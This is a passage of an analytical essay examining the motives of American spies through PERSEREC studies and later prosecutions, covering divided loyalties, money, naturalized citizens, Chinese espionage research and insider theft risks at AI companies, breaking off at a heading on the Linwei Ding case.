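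Even a spy's own use of the word "loyal" is weak evidence of divided loyalties. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who passed secrets to Moscow on and off for 15 years, wrote to his Russian handlers about "my help to you" and called himself "inveterately loyal". Nobody takes this as evidence that he was devoted to Russia. Herbig describes him as enraged about his salary, and wrote in 2017 that he thrived on beating the system.

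The 2017 report is inconsistent about what counts as divided loyalties. Herbig lists Ryan Anderson, a National Guardsman, and Hassan Abujihaad, a Navy signalman, among people who spied to ingratiate themselves. Both tried to help Al Qaeda, and her definition of divided loyalties explicitly includes supporting terrorist groups. The coders may have recorded both motives for each man, but nobody outside PERSEREC can check without the individual codes. Ingratiation was the strong motive of seven recent spies, and moving two of them to divided loyalties would put that category ahead of money.

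A spy's actions are better evidence of motive than the spy's claim to have been helping. One test is whether the person would have spied for that country without that particular friend, lover or parent. Keyser almost certainly would not have, but Montes and the Myerses probably would have, given how long they worked for Cuba and how little they gained from it.

### The objection from people who interview spies

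Psychologists and psychiatrists who have interviewed convicted spies object that labels such as money and loyalty identify only surface motives. David Charney, a psychiatrist, interviewed Hanssen, Earl Pitts (another FBI agent who spied for Moscow) and Brian Regan, the Air Force analyst who buried documents in state parks. According to Herbig's summary, Charney concluded that the underlying motive is most often an intolerable sense of failure, particularly among men.

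Terry Thompson, a CIA research psychologist, quotes Aldrich Ames as saying that what mattered was what the money said about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure". Thompson also says that a personal crisis typically builds for some time before a small event, such as one more lawyer's bill in the middle of a divorce, tips the person into spying.

Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, extend the argument to ideology. They trace the popular MICE list of motives (money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego) to the memoir of a KGB officer who defected in 1979. They argue that every motive on the list except coercion may be a form of ego, because people use beliefs as well as money to express who they think they are. Ideology may be a spy's actual motive or only an excuse for spying. They also warn that such broad categories tempt analysts to make the behavior fit.

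Project Slammer, a government program, interviewed 30 imprisoned spies. According to Charney and Irvin, its 1990 report found that the spies saw themselves as special and deserving, persuaded themselves that spying was their only option and hurt nobody, and did not consider themselves traitors. Someone who thinks this way would much rather say they spied to help Cuba than say they were angry about their career.

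PERSEREC's data offer the crisis theory only modest support. In 2017 Herbig counted four kinds of immediate trigger: 16 financial crises, 16 conflicts at work or with other people, 5 separations or divorces, and 2 threats to the spy or the spy's family. So at most 39 of the 209 people (19 percent) had a known trigger, although much of the information is missing. A third had trouble with debt. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether any of this is unusual.

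In PERSEREC's defense, its coders preferred evidence from the time of the crime, and some of that evidence is very good. In his letters to foreign leaders, Regan named a price and also complained about his small pension after 20 years of service. Abujihaad sent emails from his ship to a jihadist website, praising the fighters in its videos.

For other spies, most of the evidence about motive dates from after their spying. Herbig presents Pitts as an example of disgruntlement, even though Pitts took $200,000 from the Soviets, and relies partly on what Pitts later told a reporter about wanting to hurt the FBI. The best-known statements from spies with divided loyalties have the same weakness, because Montes, Kadish and Kendall Myers all made theirs at sentencing. Their conduct is more persuasive, since Montes's colleagues had heard her views long before the FBI did, and the Myerses worked without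 pay.

This reply answers the charge that the coders were fooled by excuses, but not the deeper objection, because letters and bank records can show what a spy asked for without showing why the spy wanted it so badly. Regan's letters prove that he wanted money and resented his pension, but they can't show whether he also felt like a failure.

But the interviewers rely on what spies say after conviction. The three men Charney interviewed had also all wanted money, so they are a poor guide to people who took none. And Charney and Irvin still use ideology as a label, listing Montes among ideologically motivated spies and describing the Cambridge Five, a group of Britons who spied for the Soviet Union, as "true believers". A sense of failure may help explain why someone becomes a spy at all, but it can't explain why Montes chose Cuba or why the Myerses worked for nothing.

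The objection also weakens the individual labels more than it weakens the trend. Wounded pride was presumably about as common among people who began spying in 1975 as among those who began in 1995. It could therefore explain the rise in divided loyalties only if recent spies were more inclined to present private grievances as principles, or if reporters and courts were more inclined to record them that way. PERSEREC has not tested either possibility.

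## What do the studies show about foreign ties and naturalized citizens?

Two-thirds of the people in the 2017 report who began spying after 1990 (44 of 67) were born in the United States. The other 23 were naturalized citizens, whose share rose from 19 percent (27 of 142) before 1990 to 34 percent. Business, professional and cultural ties to other countries also became more common among both native-born and naturalized spies.

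### Birthplace and motive

The table combines the two older cohorts in Herbig's 2017 figures. A person counts as having divided loyalties if the coders listed that motive at any rank.

| | Began 1947–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the US | 115 | 44 |
| Naturalized | 27 | 23 |
| Born in the US, with divided loyalties | 18 (16% of the native-born) | 13 (30%) |
| Naturalized, with divided loyalties | 17 (63% of the naturalized) | 17 (74%) |

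In both periods, naturalized spies were far more likely than native-born spies to act from divided loyalties. But because there were more native-born spies overall, they still make up 43 percent of the recent spies with that motive (13 of 30).

Herbig concludes that the rise in divided loyalties "should not be attributed only to" naturalized citizens. Her reason is that foreign ties also became more common among native-born spies. This evidence is indirect, because her tables don't show whether the native-born spies with foreign ties were the ones with divided loyalties.

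The motive figures support her conclusion better. If recent spies had acted from divided loyalties at the same rate as earlier ones, 16 or 17 of them would have done so, but 30 did. The growing share of naturalized citizens explains about 5 of the additional 13 or 14. About 6 more come from the native-born, 13 of whom had divided loyalties, compared with the 7 expected at their earlier rate. The remaining 2 or 3 come from a higher rate among naturalized spies. Divided loyalties would therefore have become a good deal more common even if the mix of native-born and naturalized spies had not changed.

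Six is a small number, and some of these people may be included because the recent cohort covers a broader set of offenses. Still, close to half of the trend does not involve immigrants.

The citizenship figures have been more stable than the motive figures. In Herbig's 2008 report, 13 of the 37 recent spies were naturalized (35 percent), and the share was still 34 percent after the cohort nearly doubled, with a net gain of 20 native-born spies and 10 naturalized ones. The rise of 15 percentage points since the earlier period is less certain, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 28 points if the known spies are treated as a random sample. As with motive, the 1980s were a low point, with 12 of 74 spies naturalized. The share in the 1947–1979 cohort was 22 percent, and chance could explain the difference between that and the recent 34 percent.

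### Three kinds of foreign tie

PERSEREC's coders record three kinds of tie to other countries:

- Foreign relatives or attachments are family or close friends abroad.
- Foreign connections are business or professional associates abroad.
- Foreign cultural ties are signs of continuing involvement with another country, such as repeated visits, sending money back, membership of associations, or speaking its language at home.

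One person can have all three. In the table, each percentage is a share of the group named at the top of the column.

| Kind of tie | Native-born, before 1990 (115) | Native-born, since 1990 (44) | Naturalized, before 1990 (27) | Naturalized, since 1990 (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign relatives | 29 (25%) | 9 (20%) | 25 (93%) | 22 (96%) |
| Foreign connections | 12 (10%) | 19 (43%) | 14 (52%) | 20 (87%) |
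| Foreign cultural ties | 7 (6%) | 14 (32%) | 10 (37%) | 20 (87%) |

The figures for foreign ties are high among naturalized citizens almost by definition, because nearly everyone who has moved from one country to another has relatives in the first. Herbig makes this point herself and considers the figures for native-born citizens more revealing.

In the recent cohort, about half of the spies with business or professional associates abroad were native-born (19, compared with 20 naturalized). But the native-born group was nearly twice as large, so a naturalized spy was still about twice as likely to have such associates.

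The share of native-born spies with relatives abroad fell from 21 of 53 in the 1947–1979 cohort to 9 of 44 in the recent one. The growth in foreign ties was in work and cultural involvement, which people can acquire as adults.

Birthplace is also a poor guide to where someone's ties are. George Gari, who spied for Cuba in Florida in the 1990s, was born in New York. He moved to Cuba as a child and trained there as a spy, according to authorities quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Couple Plead Guilty to Spying for Cuba*. Ben-Ami Kadish, the engineer who spied for Israel, was also born in the United States but raised abroad.

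The most serious problem with these counts is that they combine "no" and "unknown" in one row, so a spy whose foreign contacts never reached the newspapers looks the same as one who had none. For foreign connections, that row holds 116 of the 142 people who began spying before 1990. The share of all spies with known foreign connections rose from 18 percent to 58 percent. That change is too large to be chance, but better reporting could explain some of it. Reporters may also look harder for family and business abroad when the accused is an immigrant. If so, the figures exaggerate the gap between naturalized and native-born spies.

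The coding has changed as well. In 2008 Herbig reported that nobody in the earliest cohort had foreign cultural ties, and in 2017 she reported that six people did. The cohort had grown by only two people between the two reports, so the coders must have revised some old cases.

The published tables also don't show how many people had at least one tie. Among the 44 recent native-born spies, the number could be as low as 19 if everyone with relatives or cultural ties also had connections, or as high as 42 if nobody had more than one kind of tie. The figure is probably toward the lower end, because the coders usually recorded cultural ties for people who kept up their other ties.

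The tables also don't show whether the tie came before the spying, or whether it was to the country that received the secrets. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, started a consulting business whose only client was Tai Shen Kuo, the businessman who bought Pentagon information for China. Kuo had him write papers for a contact in China, then took him there to meet the contact. Fondren later exchanged dozens of emails with the contact, so he had a professional associate abroad, but one he had gained through Kuo's recruitment. The coders have not made public whether they counted this as a foreign connection. If they count such relationships, the category includes some ties that were formed through the spying.

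### One Cuban network

The Cuban network Red Avispa ("Wasp Network") had a large effect on the citizenship figures. Cuba's Directorate of Intelligence ran the network in South Florida, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Campa*. The FBI arrested ten of its members in September 1998.

In 2008 Herbig mentioned five naturalized citizens from this network. She didn't name them there, but her appendix of everyone in the database includes five of the ten people listed as arrested in CubaBrief's *25 years ago the FBI broke up the WASP Network*. All five began spying after 1990: Antonio Guerrero in 1991, Nilo Hernandez in 1992, and Linda Hernandez, Alejandro Alonso and Joseph Santos in 1994.

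One network supplied 5 of the 13 naturalized citizens among the 37 recent spies in the 2008 report. Without it, naturalized citizens would have been 25 percent of the group (8 of 32) instead of 35 percent. Their share before 1990 was 18 percent in the same report, so more than half of the rise came from that network.

The ring probably affected the motive figures too. The coders are unlikely to have put any of the five mainly under money. If all five had divided loyalties as their strong motive, leaving them out cuts that motive's 2008 lead over money from 17–10 to 12–10.

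The network matters less in the 2017 figures because the cohort is larger. By then PERSEREC had added Gari, whom the FBI arrested in 2001. Without the network's six members, naturalized citizens make up 18 of the remaining 61 recent spies (30 percent), still well above the 19 percent before 1990. The older cohorts also included spy rings, so a fair comparison removes one from them too. Removing John Walker and his three recruits changes the earlier share by less than one percentage point.

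Leaving out the Cuban network also changes the share of spies with divided loyalties who were native-born. If all six members of the network had that motive, about half of the other 24 recent spies who had it were native-born.

In the 2008 report, Hispanic Americans were 9 of the 37 recent spies, or 24 percent, which Herbig attributed particularly to Cuban intelligence sending agents into the country. In the 2017 report, they were 10 of 67, or 15 percent. The 2008 figure is a poor basis for conclusions about Hispanic employees because it largely reflected Cuba's choice of agents.

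The count of five naturalized citizens appears to be one too high, because Guerrero was born in the United States. If the coders entered him as naturalized, the 2008 total should have been 12. CubaBrief makes a similar mistake about Rene Gonzalez, a pilot in the same network who infiltrated an exile group. It describes him as a Cuban national, but he was American by birth and later had to renounce his US citizenship to stay in Cuba. He is not in PERSEREC's database. Adding him and correcting Guerrero's entry would noticeably change the figures for a group of 37.

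The network is also weak evidence about trusted employees who turn against their country. The FBI said that Linda Hernandez and her husband belonged to the Cuban military and were longtime operatives, while her lawyer said she was a housewife, not a spy (*10 Accused of Espionage in Biggest Cuban Spy Ring Ever Found*, Los Angeles Times, 1998). Gari spent much of the 1990s watching exile groups and trying unsuccessfully to help other agents get jobs at the US military headquarters for Latin America. None of the six had a security clearance, and Herbig lists all of them as passing unclassified information.

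Of the six, Guerrero comes closest to being an insider. He was a sheet-metal worker at a naval air station in Florida, where he observed aircraft landings for Cuba. An employer has good reason to worry about someone like him, but he was already working for Cuban intelligence officers while he held the job. That is a different problem from an employee whose attachment to another country slowly outweighs their attachment to the United States. The 23 naturalized spies in the 2017 report include both kinds of spy, and the published tables don't separate them.

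### The missing comparison group

PERSEREC has no comparison group, so it can report what share of spies had foreign ties but not what share of people with foreign ties spied. Readers often wrongly infer the second from the first.

Of the 67 recent spies, 61 were men, about ten for every woman. But Herbig notes that four times as many men as women work in government and military jobs with access to secrets. If men and women in those jobs were equally likely to spy, there would be four male spies for every female one. The actual ratio is about two and a half times that, so men do seem to be overrepresented, but by much less than the raw figure suggests. The overwhelming majority of men with access to secrets never betray them. This is only a rough calculation, since many of the recent spies had no such job.

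PERSEREC has no foreign-ties equivalent of the four-to-one figure. In the recent cohort, 39 of 67 spies (58 percent) had foreign connections. If 58 percent of their colleagues had them too, the connections wouldn't help a security officer identify spies. If only 20 percent did, spies would be heavily overrepresented among people with connections, but a particular colleague with a business partner in Seoul still wouldn't be a likely spy. The share of naturalized citizens among spies also lacks a comparison figure, and it could rise just because more naturalized citizens were working in sensitive jobs.

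People with security clearances are the obvious comparison group for spies who held clearances themselves, but 29 of the 67 recent spies had none when they began. Those 29 included a boat pilot, a furniture importer and a clerk in a pizza parlor, and it isn't clear which population to compare them with.

The way investigators find spies can also skew the data. Counterintelligence officers often follow foreign agents to see whom they meet, so spies with foreign contacts are easier to catch. The FBI came across Kuo's name in an address book while investigating Chi Mak, an engineer in California who was passing information to China. Surveillance of Kuo led to Gregg Bergersen, his Pentagon source. Agents arrested Kuo at Fondren's home, so they looked into Fondren as well. The FBI learned about Marta Velazquez, a lawyer for several government agencies, from Ana Montes, the Cuba analyst whom Velazquez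 had recruited. Each discovery made the FBI more likely to find another spy with ties to the same country. A spy who had no such ties, and whom no other spy could name, was more likely to stay out of the database.

The 74 percent of recent naturalized spies who had divided loyalties is probably the figure most open to misuse. If a naturalized citizen is known to have spied, it supports a guess about why. It doesn't show what share of all naturalized citizens have divided loyalties or would spy. PERSEREC identified 23 naturalized citizens who began spying within a quarter of a century, in a country with millions of naturalized citizens.

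## Do cases charged after 2015 show the same pattern?

Cases charged since 2015 show roughly the same pattern. In a selection of eleven prominent cases, money is the most common motive, by a wider margin than in Herbig's 2017 figures, and three of the eleven people seem to have acted mainly from ideology. But no full official count of motives exists for these years. Herbig's report is still the latest in PERSEREC's espionage series, so the evidence since then consists of one related PERSEREC study and the prosecutions themselves.

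### PERSEREC's study of stolen defense material

After 2017, PERSEREC widened its research from espionage to any deliberate, unauthorized removal of Defense Department material, classified or not. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who had taken material that the department created or at least partly owned. It included only people who were arrested after November 19, 1985, the date of the Stilwell Commission's report, and who were convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017.

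Only the study's arrests from 2016 and 2017 fall after the period Herbig covered, and the published tables don't separate them from the rest. Many of the people in the study, including Ana Montes and Brian Regan, are also in Herbig's database, so the two cover much the same history.

Two researchers independently coded each case on 392 variables, using public sources, and a third settled any disagreements they couldn't resolve. The report doesn't give the rate of disagreement, which would be useful because the findings depend heavily on a few people's motives.

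The researchers found at least one motive for 79 of the 83 people. Money was a motive for 40 of the 79 (51 percent), ideology for 25, revenge and career ambition for 13 each, and divided loyalties for 9. These counts overlap because they include lesser motives as well as main ones, and people had two motives on average.

PERSEREC used "divided loyalties" more narrowly here than in its espionage reports, to mean allegiance divided between two countries. It classified commitment to a belief or cause, including opposition to American policy, as ideology. Its example of divided loyalties is Dongfan Chung, the Boeing engineer who sent material to China. He was proud of his work for the United States and of the money he had saved Boeing, and said he had only wanted to help China.

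This is the closest PERSEREC has come to separating ideology from divided loyalties, which Herbig's label combines. The 25 people who acted from ideology outnumber those with divided loyalties by nearly three to one. Some of the 25 were leakers, such as Thomas Drake, who objected to domestic spying. But only six people gave material to journalists, other Americans or an archive. Even if all six acted from ideology, that leaves 19 others who did, about twice as many as had divided loyalties.

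Recombining the two categories allows a rough comparison with Herbig's figures. Between 25 and 34 of the 79 people (32 to 43 percent) had at least one of the two motives, depending on how many had both. In Herbig's figures, the share was 25 percent for people who began spying before 1990 and 45 percent for those who began later. The range here falls between those two figures, as one would roughly expect from a group that mixes the two periods.

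Jaros and colleagues also improved on one of the weaker parts of Herbig's data by telling coders not to count a handler, or anyone posing as one, as a foreign contact. This kept ties formed only through spying out of the total. Even so, 44 of the 83 people (53 percent) had relatives, friends or associates abroad who might have created a risk. Without a comparison group, it isn't clear whether that share is high.

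The study also matched people's behavior before arrest with the 13 guidelines for granting security clearances, and 73 of the 83 matched the one on "foreign preference". That figure is of limited use because 71 of the 73 had acted to serve a foreign interest against American national security, which for most of them just means that they had spied. Only 19 had said or done something that showed allegiance to another country, such as planning to defect.

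Only 21 people matched anything in the guideline on finances, so the researchers infer that those who wanted money were motivated by greed rather than debt. That may be true of many of them, but newspapers don't reliably report debts.

Only nine people seem to have taken or kept a job in order to steal from it. Twenty had a setback at work, such as a demotion, that contributed to their decision. In 32 cases someone noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. The researchers concluded that the people they studied had no common demographic profile, apart from being male.

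### Eleven later prosecutions

The table lists prominent cases charged in 2016 or later and is not exhaustive. Each person is a US citizen who had access to secrets through government, military or contract work. Prosecutors accused each of them of passing or offering secrets to a foreign state or its agents, or of secretly working for a foreign state.

| Person and year charged | Spying began | Naturalized? | Recipient | Payment | Motive best supported | Outcome |
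|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Mallory, 2017 | 2017 | Not stated | China | $25,000 | Money | Convicted |
| Jerry Lee, 2018 | 2010 | Yes | China | Hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash deposits | Money | Convicted |
| Ron Hansen, 2018 | 2014 | Not stated | China | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Money | Convicted |
| Monica Witt, 2019 | 2012 (alleged) | No | Iran | None known | Ideology, on thin evidence | Charged, still at large |
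| Alexander Ma, 2020 | 2001 | Yes | China | $50,000 at the first meeting | Money or attachment to China | Convicted |
| Mariam Thompson, 2020 | 2019 | Yes | A man linked to Hezbollah | None known | Ingratiation | Convicted |
| Jonathan Toebbe, 2021 | 2020 | Not stated | FBI agents posing as foreign officials | $100,000 in cryptocurrency | Money | Convicted |
| Manuel Rocha, 2023 | By 1981 | Yes | Cuba | None known | Ideology | Convicted |
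| Jinchao Wei, 2023 | 2022 | Yes | China | More than $12,000 | Money | Convicted |
| Korbein Schultz, 2024 | 2022 | Not stated | A buyer in China | $42,000 | Money | Convicted |
| Nathan Laatsch, 2025 | 2025 | Not stated | FBI agents posing as officials of a friendly state | None known; asked for citizenship | Ideology | Convicted |

The best-supported motive is money in six of the eleven cases and ideology in three. Thompson, a military linguist in Iraq, gave the names of American informants to a man she was in love with, which PERSEREC would call ingratiation. Ma's case could be classified under either money or divided loyalties.

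There is little doubt about the motive for some of the six. Mallory, a former CIA officer, wrote to his Chinese contact that "my object is to be paid", as Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. Lee, another former CIA officer, was born in Hong Kong and was living there when two Chinese intelligence officers approached him in April 2010. According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*, they told him they had $100,000 in cash ready as a gift and offered to take care of him "for life". The next month he began depositing large sums in his Hong Kong bank account. Prosecutors described his motive as greed, though his birthplace alone might have suggested loyalty to China.

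Five of the eleven began spying before 2015: Rocha, Ma, Lee, Witt and Hansen. Rocha would belong in one of PERSEREC's Cold War cohorts and the other ten in the recent one. Adding those ten to Herbig's 67 would put 31 or 32 people under money and 26 or 27 under divided loyalties, depending on how Ma is classified. Divided loyalties would then account for about 35 percent of the recent cohort, compared with 36 percent in the 2017 report.

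These cases slightly widen money's narrow lead and barely change the rise in divided loyalties. The calculation is only an illustration, since PERSEREC's coders might classify some of these cases differently, and a different selection would give different totals. Two other well-known cases would add one to each side. Peter Debbins, a former Special Forces officer, admitted to helping Russian intelligence, partly out of sympathy for Russia. Jareh Dalke, a former National Security Agency employee with heavy debts, tried to sell secrets to someone he thought was a Russian agent.

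The column on naturalization needs even more care. Five of the eleven are naturalized, and Witt is the only one the table lists as born in the United States. Those six cases are a poor guide to the share of immigrants among recent spies, because official announcements tend to mention naturalization and leave out birth in the United States. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Arrested and Charged with Espionage* (2020) calls Ma "a naturalized U.S. citizen born in Hong Kong", while its *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage* calls Mallory only "a United States citizen". Most of the people marked "not stated" were probably born citizens.

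The official count has the same gap. Jaros and colleagues could establish citizenship at birth for only 57 of 83 people, and 17 of those 57 (30 percent) were naturalized. If the other 26 were all citizens at birth, the naturalized share would be 20 percent.

Naturalization is also a poor predictor of which country a person will help, or why. Rocha was born in Colombia and worked for Cuba. Wei, a sailor born in China, began sending Navy material to a Chinese officer for pay while his application for American citizenship was pending. Of the five naturalized people in the table, only Ma is on record expressing loyalty to his country of origin.

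The rule leaves out leaks to the press and the public, which Herbig included in 2017. It therefore excludes Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst who leaked documents about Israeli plans to strike Iran, and Ian Brinksman, a contractor whom the FBI arrested on October 23, 2026. Brinksman was charged with giving intelligence reports to a reporter he knew meant to publish them, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). Counting leakers would probably raise the share of people who acted for a cause.

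### Ron Hansen and the money

Hansen, a retired Army warrant officer who spoke fluent Mandarin and Russian, became a civilian case officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2006. DefenceTalk reported that he was in deep financial trouble from 2013 to 2016 and that, according to investigators, Chinese intelligence paid him more than $800,000.

Chinese agents approached a former intelligence officer in early 2014, according to the Justice Department's *Former Intelligence Officer Convicted of Attempted Espionage Sentenced to 10 Years*. He began meeting them regularly in China, where they told him what information they wanted. He no longer had a security clearance, so he tried to recruit someone who did. From May 2016 he pressed a serving case officer for secrets and explained how to record them without being detected and how to launder the payments. The case officer reported him and became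 an FBI informant.

On June 2, 2018, the officer gave Hansen classified documents about American military readiness. Hansen read them, took notes, and said he would remember most of the details and hide the notes in an electronic document he would write at the airport. The FBI arrested him on his way to his flight to China. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 10 years.

A coder using PERSEREC's categories would probably record that Hansen had professional associates in China and visited regularly, which would add him to the count of spies with foreign ties. But nothing in the public account suggests that he cared whether China prospered. His case shows why counting spies with foreign ties doesn't measure their motives.

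His case also fits the account in *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder 2017), a CIA journal article on the psychology of spying. Wilder's three conditions for spying are a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity to find a safe customer. Wilder thinks the internet has changed opportunity the most, because would-be spies and recruiters can now find each other easily. Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, met his buyer through a website for freelance work. Li Tian, an Army lieutenant, allegedly emailed a contact in China in 2021 to ask about a "job opportunity". According to Court Watch, prosecutors say that Tian, another soldier and a former soldier later sold military documents.

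If that is right, selling secrets no longer requires a risky visit to an embassy, and more people may try it. But the same anonymity helps the FBI. Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, and Laatsch, an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, both mistook undercover agents for representatives of a foreign government.

### Monica Witt and ideology

Michigan Public's *Ex-Air Force Counterintelligence Agent Charged With Giving Secrets To Iran* (2019) reports that Witt was born and raised in Texas. Her work in Air Force counterintelligence took her to the Middle East from 2003 to 2008, and in 2010 she became a contractor with a high-level clearance. FEDagent's *Former Counterintelligence Agent Charged With Spying for Iran* describes her 2012 trip to Iran to take part in an event condemning American moral standards. She defected the next year.

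Prosecutors allege that she gave Iran the code name and mission of a secret Defense Department program, revealed the identity of an American intelligence officer, and researched her former colleagues so that Iran could target them. They say the conspiracy ran from about January 2012 to about May 2015, according to KRDO. In May 2026 the FBI offered $200,000 for information leading to her arrest, according to CBS News' *FBI offers $200,000 for info on ex-Air Force officer*.

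Witt's actions are the evidence that ideology motivated her. People who want only money don't usually attend political events in the country that will pay them and then move there for good. But no court has tested the charges or heard her side, and a defector may also be fleeing something at home. PERSEREC could still include her as a defector.

Rocha is a stronger example of ideological motivation. He rose through the State Department to become ambassador to Bolivia while secretly working for Cuba. An undercover FBI agent recorded him praising Fidel Castro and calling the United States the enemy. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

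Prosecutors charged Rocha more than four decades after he began spying, which fits the suggestion that spies who act from conviction are discovered late. Four of the six who spied for money faced charges within about two years of starting. But the pattern does not always hold, since Laatsch acted from conviction and the FBI caught him within months.

Laatsch worked in his agency's Insider Threat Division (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). He offered secrets because he objected to the Trump administration, and he asked for citizenship of the country he thought he was helping. Under PERSEREC's definition that counts as divided loyalties, although he seems to have wanted a new country more than he was acting on an old attachment to one. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026.

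### Alexander Ma and "the motherland"

Ties to a country of origin are central to Ma's case but hard to interpret. He was born in Hong Kong in 1952, when it was a British colony, and moved to Honolulu in about 1968, according to an FBI affidavit that the Justice Department (2020) filed. He worked for the CIA from 1982 to 1989 and later lived in Shanghai.

In March 2001, officers of Shanghai's State Security Bureau contacted Ma, mainly to reach a relative of his who had also worked for the CIA. Ma persuaded the relative to meet them, and the two men spent three days with the officers in a Hong Kong hotel room. The relative gave the officers a large volume of secrets in return for $50,000 in cash, which a video shows Ma counting.

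The FBI already knew about Ma's Chinese contacts when it hired him as a linguist in Honolulu in 2004. The job was a ruse to watch him, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*. When prosecutors announced the charges in 2020, they did not mention a ruse and said he had stolen secret documents from the office for six years. The later account, based on his plea agreement, presents him chiefly as a go-between. In 2006, according to that account, he also got the relative to identify at least two people from photographs for Chinese intelligence.

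In August 2020, Ma told an undercover FBI employee posing as a Chinese intelligence officer that he wanted "the motherland" to succeed. That remark is the evidence of loyalty, and Ma accepted money from the employee at the same meeting.

The remark is poor evidence of why Ma began spying, because he made it 19 years later to someone he had good reason to please. The cash in the hotel room dates from the right time, but it paid for the relative's secrets, and Ma's share is unclear. Family may also have mattered, since he brought the relative in. Money and attachment to China probably both played a part, but the public record doesn't show which mattered more. Whichever motive came first, a security officer who asked in 2001 about Ma's relatives, his years in Shanghai and his contacts there would have had good reason to keep asking.

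### Studies of Chinese espionage

Researchers have counted far more Chinese cases than PERSEREC has, but they have mostly recorded who sponsored the spying and what the spies wanted to steal. *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage* (Eftimiades, 2020) describes 595 cases. Of these, 435 targeted technologies or information that Chinese policy documents list as goals, and employees of state-owned companies carried out about 23 percent. By February 2025 Eftimiades, a former American intelligence officer, had collected 855 cases. China's Ministry of State Security accounted for half of them and the Chinese army for almost 30 percent, according to The Bureau.

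Eftimiades says China uses status, money and the threat of punishment to get its own citizens to help, but his article doesn't count motives. His cases also cover a different population, including engineers who steal as part of their job because a Chinese employer orders it, and Chinese citizens coerced by the fear of punishment at home. Most such people would never appear in PERSEREC's data, which is limited to Americans.

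All six China cases in the table involved payment, and money is the best-supported motive in five of them. Six cases are too few to show how China usually recruits, especially since most of these people had unusually valuable knowledge to sell. But they don't fit the old idea that China relies on the loyalty of ethnic Chinese amateurs. According to Axios' *New book unveils China's formidable spy agencies* (2020), Peter Mattis and Matthew Brazil also reject that idea in their book and say that China's agencies employ trained professionals who work much like other countries' spies. Eftimiades emphasizes ordinary people with little or no training more than they do, although he also notes improving technique in the cases of Mallory and Hansen.

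Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, identified 1,485 people who spied on government or private targets in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of the 276 who spied for China, 62 percent were born there and 24 percent in the United States, according to the Cato Institute, which published the study. Those figures include trade-secret cases and foreign nationals, and birthplace doesn't show how many of the 62 percent acted from loyalty.

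Some published totals count incidents rather than people. A survey by CSIS, a Washington research institute, lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage since 2000, including covert influence operations. The headline of *House report*, The Record's article on a congressional report, places the 224 incidents within three years, but the article itself gives the period as 2000 to 2023.

Any tally of prosecutions also depends on whom prosecutors choose to charge. Andrew Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* examined a random sample of 136 cases, with 187 defendants, charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015, and found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, disputes the study's methods and argues that nationality, not ethnicity, is the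 key variable in these cases. The dispute concerns trade secrets, and ten of the eleven people in the table were convicted, but the table can't include anyone investigators overlooked.

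## What do espionage cases at AI companies show about nationalist motives?

Espionage cases at AI companies have so far shown very little about nationalist motives. In the best-documented case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets, but the judge found too little evidence that he had meant to help the Chinese government. A later accusation at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is untested and has produced no direct evidence that an employee acted out of loyalty to a foreign state.

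PERSEREC's findings only partly fill this gap, because AI companies differ from the Defense Department in whom they employ, how much they pay and what spies could steal from them.

### What counts as a nationalist risk

The nationalist risk at an AI company is that an employee will pass model weights, code or research to a state out of loyalty to it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without paying to train it. This definition applies to employees of any origin, because an American with no foreign relatives can be loyal to another state, and an immigrant can steal for reasons unrelated to their country of birth.

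Employees may pass the same files to the same state for quite different reasons.

| Reason | PERSEREC's nearest category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the state | Divided loyalties | Ben-Ami Kadish, who gave Israel documents from an Army arsenal and took no money |
| Money | Money | Ron Hansen, whom Chinese intelligence paid hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Career ambition | Recognition | An engineer who founds a company abroad on a former employer's designs |
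| Pressure | Coercion | An employee whose relatives a foreign government threatens |
| Deception by a friend or partner | Ingratiation, in some cases | Gregg Bergersen, who believed that his Pentagon information was going to Taiwan |

States use several recruitment methods at once. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) describes a German case in which prosecutors accuse a married couple of cultivating professors of AI and other subjects. The couple allegedly drew some of them to China to give paid lectures that were presented as civilian but were actually for state arms companies. Taiwan says that Chinese operatives look on social media for soldiers in debt, offer them loans, and then press them for secrets. If these accounts are right, China did not need the loyalty of either group, because the professors were deceived and the soldiers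 were in financial trouble.

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, warned investors before its stock market listing in November 2026 that people had been applying for jobs there under false identities. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). An applicant with a false identity may be loyal to the state that sent him, but he is working for it before he arrives, like the members of the Cuban network Red Avispa. An employee under pressure may have no loyalty to the state pressuring him.

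### Linwei Ding and Google

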